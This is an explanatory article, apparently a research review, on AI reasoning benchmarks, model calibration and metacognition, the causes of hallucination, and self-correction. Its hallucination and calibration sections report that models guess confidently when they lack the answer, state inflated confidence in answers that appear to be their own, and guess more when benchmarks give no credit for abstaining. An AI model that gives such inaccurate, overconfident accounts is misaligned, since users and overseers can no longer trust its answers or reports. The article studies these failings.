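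In another test, Astra could run its own code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 needed a check like this in ka59, where finishing the first level left it with a false belief about clicking.

### Where the scores stood in December

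By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. However, scores vary widely with the harness. Citing the foundation's results of 4 December, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the provider adapter but 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, scored 97.5 per cent with the adapter and 49.8 per cent with the standard harness. Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent. Even the best models therefore still score much lower when they have to decide for themselves what to write down.

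Three other models on ARC Prize's list have similar scores on the older puzzles but very different scores on the games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles give the solver all the examples it needs. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model has to collect the examples itself, remember them and work out the goal. The two weaker models can evidently infer many rules from examples, so their low scores on the games point to trouble with exploration, memory or finding the goal. Differences in harness, or in how much each model had practiced on similar games, could also contribute.

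Good organisation can make up for some of these weaknesses. The system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) runs offline on an open model with 176 billion weights. It tests ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, which is more evidence against the argument that a model with fixed weights can't take in a new problem. Frieder credits many design and training choices together rather than any single one.

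These results don't show that the best models can learn any unfamiliar world. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. In most real tasks, a model would have to deal with chance, changing conditions and goals that people disagree about.

### New proofs in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are novel in a different way. Mathematicians have defined them exactly, but nobody has found the answer, so a model can't have read it in training. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has proved one of these, the cycle double cover conjecture. It states that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, it has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The same model scored only 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness.

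More proofs followed that autumn. Faisal mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. He also mentions Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In ARC Prize's view, such proofs need the same skills as its games, including exploration, planning and memory.

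The proofs refute the claim that language models can only retrieve solutions they have seen. They are consistent with a narrower claim by Chollet and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning is reliable only when the training data covers the subject well and the task provides feedback that a computer can check. Mathematics meets both conditions. A model that proves a new theorem has usually been trained on a lot of text about the objects involved, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to find out what the objects are.

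ARC Prize plans to use ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal expects in early 2027, to test whether models can come up with new ideas. Failures to do so may be harder to explain than failures in the games, where ARC Prize could compare a model's reasoning with the true rules and find the move where it went wrong.

Suppose a language model tried and failed to invent a better way to train AI models. It might have lacked a good world model of training, so it couldn't predict which changes would help. It might also have tried too narrow a range of ideas or misjudged its own results. Nobody has a full set of rules for how training works, so it would be much harder to tell which explanation was right than in a task whose rules are fully known.

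## Do language models know what they know?

A model that misjudges its own results monitors itself poorly, however good its world model is. The simplest case to study is a single question with a known answer. The model answers and indicates its confidence, and researchers check whether its more confident answers are more often correct.

### Ten answers, two scores

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same five right. The table gives each model's confidence in each answer, in per cent.

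| | Five right answers | Five wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60, 60, 60, 40, 40 | 60, 60, 40, 40, 40 |
| Model B | 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 85, 85, 85, 85, 85 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A gets three of five answers right at 60 per cent confidence and two of five right at 40 per cent. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its error is 0. Model B has gaps of 0.05 and 0.85 in two groups of equal size, so its error is 0.45.

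AUROC measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 25 pairs, so it scores 1. Model A does so in 9 pairs, gives equal confidence in 12 and gives the wrong answer higher confidence in 4, so it scores (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60.

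Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B is more useful to anyone who knows that its answers are wrong when it reports 85 per cent confidence. Relabelling Model B's confidence levels would fix its calibration completely, but would do little to make Model A more useful, because Model A gives the same confidence levels to right and wrong answers.

### What Anthropic found in 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion weights, most of them base models, trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the lettered options closely matched how often those options were right. This calibration got worse when one option was "none of the above", which the models tended not to choose.

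For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, and better in larger models. But this probability was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The model answered each trivia question 30 times, and an extra output learned to predict the share of right answers. This output had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. The prediction also changed with the context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the predicted chance of a right answer was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the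 answer.

### Three signals that disagree

Later research compares three signals of confidence: the probabilities a model gives to its answer tokens, the confidence it states in words or numbers, and the output of a probe trained to predict correctness from its activations.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that token probabilities usually track accuracy from question to question better than stated confidence does. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites results consistent with this. These results use the M-ratio, which divides the information in a model's confidence by the amount expected from its performance on the task. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the information that went into the answer. One study of small open models found ratios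 of about 0.85 to 1.05 using token probabilities. Another study, which used stated confidence and different models, found ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92.

Some of that loss comes from how models use numbers. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they gave one of three values more than three quarters of the time. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence also varies between responses that give the same answer.

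However, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B assesses its answer before it reads the request to rate its confidence, and retrieves that assessment later. The model read a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and then the request. Changing the activations at the line break in layers 21 to 25 raised or lowered the rating, while changing them at the last token of the prompt worked best in layers 30 to 35.

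In another test, Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The stored assessment also explained much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities could not. But these results show only that the model evaluates answers, and it might evaluate someone else's answer in the same way.

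Probes often score highest, but their scores can fall on subjects outside their training data. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) reports that a probe on Llama-3-8B predicted whether the model's answers were right on one factual dataset with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for token probabilities. On questions from subjects the probe had not been trained on, its score fell to 0.70. Token probabilities did slightly better on those questions, at 0.73, when the prompt told the model to answer in one word.

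### What post-training does to each signal

Next-token training encourages honest probabilities. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, and in cases like this the first is right 60 per cent of the time. If the model gives the first answer probability *p*, its expected training loss is

−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = 0.6. Now suppose a developer gives the model one point for each right answer. Its expected reward is

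0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*,

which is highest when *p* = 1. This reward pushes the model to choose the likelier answer every time, so its token probabilities no longer express any doubt.

Experiments support this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that even small base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and that post-training could make them poorly calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured this effect in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The table gives the six models' average calibration error before post-training, and after it in the usual chat format.

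| Signal | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each lettered option | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about an option | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Post-training raised accuracy by about five percentage points but more than tripled the error in the first row. The last two rows look especially bad partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, so a model that agreed with every option would be wrong three times out of four.

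The chat format added another bias, as many models state higher confidence in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, although the difference was under two points for the largest Llama model. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that the models they studied couldn't distinguish their own text from anyone else's, a distinction the chat format makes possible.

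Post-training seems to do less harm to discrimination than to calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that flattening a chat model's probabilities by the same factor on every question largely restored its calibration on three tests. This uniform correction adds no information about individual questions, so the useful information must have survived post-training. Liu and colleagues' survey cites a comparison in which a Llama 3 base model and its chat version were almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

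Seo and colleagues trained their probes on chat models, so post-training doesn't completely erase the information that probes read. They didn't run the same probes on the base models, so we can't tell whether post-training removes some of it.

Written reasoning can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models became underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned before answering. The survey describes a study, limited to digit-manipulation tasks, in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made their confidence less informative.

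### How models compare with people

Steyvers and Peters find that both people and language models are often overconfident. In one study, people's and models' confidence was about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. But AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, and the study did not correct for this, so the result can't show that people and models are equally good at judging their own answers.

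Feedback can improve people's calibration, but Steyvers and Peters found no evidence that it improves their discrimination. In a language model, fine-tuning can improve both. The gains partly carry over to new subjects, but not to a different way of expressing the same judgement. A model trained to give a numerical confidence in one answer does no better at choosing which of two questions it is more likely to get right.

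According to Liu and colleagues, models also struggle, unlike people, to adjust their confidence after seeing how they did on a task.

Human raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident, which may explain why models trained on their preferences seldom express doubt. Users also take a longer answer as a sign that the model is more confident, even when its confidence is the same.

### Answer or delegate

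Animals can't report how sure they are, so researchers let them skip trials they expect to fail. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to test models without relying on what they say about themselves. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees a teammate's results on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. Ackerman had already tested which questions the model could answer, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it would have got wrong.

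A model could do well just by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's topic, length, answer type and share of non-alphabetic characters, and for human ratings of difficulty where available. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

With these controls, the correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier results was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the remaining variation. The correlation with the uncertainty in the model's earlier token probabilities reached nearly 0.5, or about 25 per cent. The second measure is fairer in one respect, because it doesn't penalise a model for being confidently wrong. Newer models generally did better, but the newest dated from August 2025, so these figures may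 understate what current models can do.

The models often used their confidence badly. Some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate that had answered everything correctly. Nearly 30 per cent of the surface cues that predicted delegation appeared in questions on which the model was better than average. Several models, for instance, delegated questions with numerical answers, which they were good at. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever led its team to a higher score than either partner would have got alone, with gains of 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

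A model might also delegate because no answer token is as probable as the token for "delegate", which would not require the model to assess its knowledge. Ackerman tested this by having models first output only their decision, then answer in a later step if they had decided to answer. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

His second game tested whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that knew what it would say could avoid repeating it. He compared the results with those from a neutral request, in which he told the model that a transmission had been lost. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as perfect self-knowledge would allow. For three OpenAI models, he could rule out random guessing, deliberately implausible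 choices and added noise as explanations for the changes on both sets of questions he analysed.

### A hard question or a gap in the model's own knowledge?

A model could do well at separating the questions it can answer from those it can't by judging only how obscure each question is, without any access to its own knowledge. Every model is likely to know the capital of France, for example, but few will know who won a village chess tournament in 1931. Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem in 2022. Ackerman's controls reduce it, but a model may recognise signs of difficulty that he did not control for.

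Seo and colleagues tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. They gave the questions to a text encoder with only 22.7 million weights and no access to Llama, then trained a classifier on its output. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. On the dataset where it scored 0.83, a probe of Llama itself scored 0.89. When the test questions came from new subjects, the probe's score fell to 0.70 and the classifier's to 0.58, so the gap doubled. Even this gap may not reflect self-knowledge, because such a small encoder contains little information about which facts are obscure.

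A large language model is a better control because it has this knowledge too. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions Llama would answer correctly, without showing either model Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly reports that models' descriptions of themselves were stable but fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them.

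However, this comparison can hide self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions. If Qwen predicted that Llama knew exactly what Qwen knew, it would be right about four times out of five.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. A question's general difficulty helps much less there because it is the same for both models. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations consistently outperformed a probe on another model's, by about 5 per cent. The other model's probe is at a disadvantage on these questions, since anything it picks up about its own model's knowledge leads it to the wrong prediction. But even if this explains the gap, it would still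 mean that activations contain information about what a particular model knows.

Kadavath and colleagues had tried an early version of this test on two models with different training data. Each model rated its chance of knowing the answer about six percentage points higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could. The two studies used different methods, and both found a small but real signal.

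Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage in maths at any depth in the network. On factual questions, the advantage grew from the early and middle layers onward, as one would expect if it came from memory retrieval. One possible reason for the difference is that a model has either stored a fact or not before it processes the question, and it may have circuits that recognise familiar names. Success on a maths problem depends on steps the model hasn't yet computed, although it might still detect a mistake while working.

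These probes show that the information exists but not whether a model acts on it. A delegation game limited to questions that only one of two similar models can answer would test both. If a model still delegated the questions it couldn't answer, general difficulty would be a poor explanation for its choices.

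## Is hallucination a failure of knowledge, of self-monitoring or of incentives?

A language model's activations carry some information about which questions it will get wrong, but models make poor use of it. This suggests that a model may hallucinate because it fails to act on any sign that it lacks the answer. It might also hallucinate because what it has learned about the world is wrong, or because its developers rewarded guessing. The three explanations are compatible, and different errors fit different ones.

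### Two kinds of false statement

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They also asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told the model to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Researchers call the first kind of error intrinsic because it contradicts the prompt, and the second extrinsic because it contradicts the training data or the outside world. A lack of knowledge can explain the wrong birthdays but not the wrong count, since the prompt contained the word. The model probably miscounted because it receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

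Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on what it is compared with. If a summary of a news article adds a true fact that the article doesn't mention, it is unfaithful to the article but not false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) therefore proposes that every test should specify a reference world (the facts and rules that count as true), how much of that world the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Under this definition, a hallucination is a failure to model the reference world accurately.

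### A wrong picture of the world

Marcus blames hallucination on the lack of a world model. In his main example, ChatGPT described the American actor and comedian Harry Shearer as British, even though Wikipedia gives his birthplace as Los Angeles and thousands of web pages discuss where he grew up. Marcus concludes that ChatGPT has no stable record of Shearer and puts together scraps of text anew each time, so it may call him American on another day. He gives the same explanation for a Chicago Sun-Times summer reading list that attributed made-up books to real authors.

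Shearer's case is good evidence that a model can get a fact wrong even if it appeared many times in the training data, but it doesn't show why. If the same model correctly named Los Angeles when asked for his birthplace, it had stored the fact and failed to use it in the biography. If it named London, the stored information was wrong.

Marcus thinks a proper database of authors and books would have prevented the invented titles. This is partly because a database returns nothing when no entry matches, whereas a language model always has a most probable next token. A database therefore provides a simple form of self-monitoring as well as a record of the world, and the lack of either could explain the invented titles.

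*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities better by testing models on worlds whose full state is known: small grid worlds with fires and floods, chess positions, and transcripts of an AI agent's work in a Linux terminal. The table gives percentage error rates for GPT-5.5, then Claude Opus 4.6, both with written reasoning. Chess has no questions of the last type because the board is always fully visible.

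| What the question requires | Grid worlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the current state | 0.4 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 22.7 | 0.9 / 9.5 |
| Keeping track of earlier states | 5.9 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 2.8 / 10.2 |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3 / 25.2 | 1.0 / 48.0 | 0.9 / 10.4 |
| Recognising that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1 / 3.4 | – | 23.1 / 39.4 |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread the information it was given. Most of its other errors came from mispredicting what would happen in the grid worlds or giving a definite answer about the terminal when the transcript didn't contain one.

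The prediction errors fit the world-model explanation, because the models had the information they needed but applied the rules wrongly. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In the grid worlds, it raised Opus 4.6's error rate on causes and effects from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate state. Models also tended to trust written statements over what they could observe. In one level, Opus got 42.0 per cent of questions wrong with an accurate notice board present and 28.4 per cent wrong without it.

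The terminal errors fit less well. GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer to almost a quarter of the terminal questions for which the right response was "cannot determine". But it made errors on less than 3 per cent of every other type of question about the terminal, so it had a very accurate picture of what had happened there.

Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is fundamentally a failure of world modelling, but this conclusion follows partly from how they define hallucination. Any false answer contradicts the reference world, whether the model misunderstood that world or guessed about a part it hadn't seen.

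### A check on familiar names

A model needs some signal that it lacks the answer if it is to avoid guessing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong.

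The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, in all four categories. For example, one feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Changing these features changed whether the chat model declined to answer:

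- When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player.
- When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. Overall, though, this reduced refusals only slightly.
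- When they removed the unknown-name direction from the weights, refusals fell sharply.

The unknown-name feature also made later heads attend less to the name. Those heads normally retrieve facts about it, so the feature can interfere with recall as well as trigger a refusal. But the changes were about twice as large as the whole normal activation, so they don't show how much the features matter at ordinary strength. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model.

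Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. Lindsey and colleagues traced such a connection in their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, plays. Without the chat format, Haiku completed it with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

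The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features in Haiku, so Haiku declines by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. Michael Jordan's name activates these suppressing features and Haiku answers "Basketball", but Batkin's name doesn't, so Haiku declines. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes expressed doubt.

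This mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper when asked about Josh Batson, who is less well known. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and Haiku declined to answer when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough.

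The self-monitoring explanation fits this case well. Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, but the question asked for a particular fact about him, and recognising a name is a poor test of whether that fact is available. The mechanism that decides whether to answer worked as usual but relied on the wrong signal. However, this circuit explains only part of the behaviour. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

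In other cases, the signal may be right but too weak to change the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before each response began, they computed

Δ = (score of the best token that starts an answer) − (score of the best token that starts an abstention).

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer and a negative Δ predicts that it will abstain, and these predictions matched the model's response 97.6 per cent of the time. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.81), but it was still positive or zero for 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Some parts of the network pushed towards answering in earlier layers, and others pushed towards abstaining in later layers, but often too weakly to reverse the decision.

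Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. The AUROC for Δ was only 0.81, so moving its threshold couldn't correct every error. But a small classifier that read the relevant parts of the network made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ did. The models therefore had useful information that didn't reach the output.

The questions had no definite answer, or the prompt left out information needed to answer them, so a model could recognise many of them from the text alone, without assessing its own memory. The study is therefore better evidence about how models decide to abstain than about whether they can tell what they know.

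### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a third explanation, based on what developers reward. It begins with a mathematical argument that base models will produce falsehoods even if their training text contains none. Suppose we give a model a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model judges a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

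generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

|*V*| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training distribution. Ordinary next-token training tends to make δ small.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date's probability is below the cut-off, so the model judges them all invalid. That judgement is wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, and right for the errors, so the judging error rate is 0.5. With δ = 0, the generation error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

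The general proof relies on the same effect. A calibrated model must give the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in real text. Each valid statement in this group can take only a tiny share, so most of the rest goes to errors. In the birthday example, the model's probabilities accurately reflect its lack of information about the date. The false claim appears when the software picks one date and prints it as the answer.

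For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the researchers also prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. That share is a standard estimate of how many other facts never appeared in the data. If 20 per cent of birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. A correction for sample size reduces this lower bound by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but by half a point with a billion.

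The second result doesn't explain the error about Shearer, since his nationality appeared many times. It doesn't explain invented book titles well, either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that publications usually get many mentions, yet models often invent references. They suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database, which is close to Marcus's view.

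Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of printing a guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes it worth guessing, even 1 in 365 for a birthday. The table shows how penalties change this.

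| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In their 2026 paper, they tested how such scoring affects a simple method of reducing hallucination. A model answers a question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores in the paper.

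| | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The result also supports the self-monitoring explanation. The check gave the models no new facts and relied only on guesses tending to vary between attempts, so the models could have detected many of their errors but didn't when they answered only once.

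The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. The models abstained more when the stated stakes were higher, but they still guessed too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model about an incentive evidently isn't enough. The model may have learned a strong habit of guessing, or it may overestimate its chance of being right.

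None of this proves that benchmarks caused the habit of guessing. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, penalise wrong answers for only one, and compare how often each guesses on new subjects.

### Must every model hallucinate?

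Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, present several proofs that hallucination is inevitable. The first uses diagonalisation, a method from the mathematics of infinite sets. They list all possible language models and all possible inputs, then define the true answer to the first input as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second input as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one input.

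The proof is valid, but its "truth" is an artificial function chosen to disagree with every model on the list. The proof doesn't show that questions about birthdays, court cases or medicine have this structure. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because the true answer is always something else.

The second proof is meant to show that each model is wrong about infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't work as printed. It matches input *k* with model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder after dividing *k* by *k* + 1, which is always *k*. Each model therefore gets only one input, as in the first proof. Matching each model with infinitely many inputs would fix the mistake, but the same objections would apply.

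Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A language model that must answer yes or no will therefore make infinitely many errors. A model that may abstain can avoid them all by running the program for a million steps, then answering "yes" if it has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. Mohsin and colleagues dismiss refusal because it "reveals incompleteness", but incompleteness is a limit on knowledge, and answering "I don't know" is not a hallucination.

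They also argue, correctly, that a finite model can't store unlimited facts, but the model needn't make up the facts it hasn't stored. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their bound allows for this, because a model that never errs can satisfy it with a large δ.

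An earlier proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has a different limitation. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the proof counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the distribution of documents used for training. If that distribution is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

Abstention doesn't make the problem easy, because a system that refuses nearly everything is safe but useless. A useful system has to recognise which of its many possible answers are unreliable. The proofs show that no model can know everything, but not how well a model can detect the gaps in its knowledge.

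### What current models do when they don't know

A test can separate ignorance from guessing by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measuring how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, this rate was 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to the website Live in the Future. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all the questions.

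The report *Jais 3* (November 2026) made a similar comparison on SimpleQA-Verified, another set of factual questions. Two of the three frontier models tested guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer correctly. All six models in the Jais 3 family, which specialises in Arabic, mostly abstained on such questions in both Arabic and English. The models produced these results with a high level of written reasoning.

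Differences in knowledge can't easily explain such large gaps, because the measure excludes the questions each model answered correctly. The gaps fit the incentive explanation better, since developers can choose how much to reward abstention. Differences in self-monitoring may also contribute, because a model can't abstain selectively without some sign that its answer is unreliable.

Invented concepts provide another test, because no model can have learned what they mean. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the core models, which included versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, hallucinated 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed. In many cases, then, a model could deny that a concept existed when asked directly, but explained it when the question assumed it existed. That looks like a failure of control, although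 asking whether something exists also hints that it might not.

The rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. Models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a general tendency to abstain, which a developer can increase without making the model better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

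## Can a model notice errors in its own reasoning as it works?

Saying "I don't know" helps when a model lacks a fact. But a model can have all the information it needs for a long calculation and still get one step wrong, and it then has to catch the mistake while it works.

The earlier ten-step sequence from 7 to 10 halves each even number and turns each odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. If a model writes 50 instead of 52 after 17, then follows the rule for the remaining five steps, it ends at 58. Detecting the error means recognising that something in the working is wrong. Locating it means finding the step from 17 to 50, and correcting it means writing 52 and redoing the five steps that follow. A model that rechecks only its last few steps will miss the error, because those steps follow the rule.

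### Why early tests of self-correction were misleading

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models gave better answers after criticising their first attempts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that these gains disappeared when the models had no outside help. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review attached. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

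| | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
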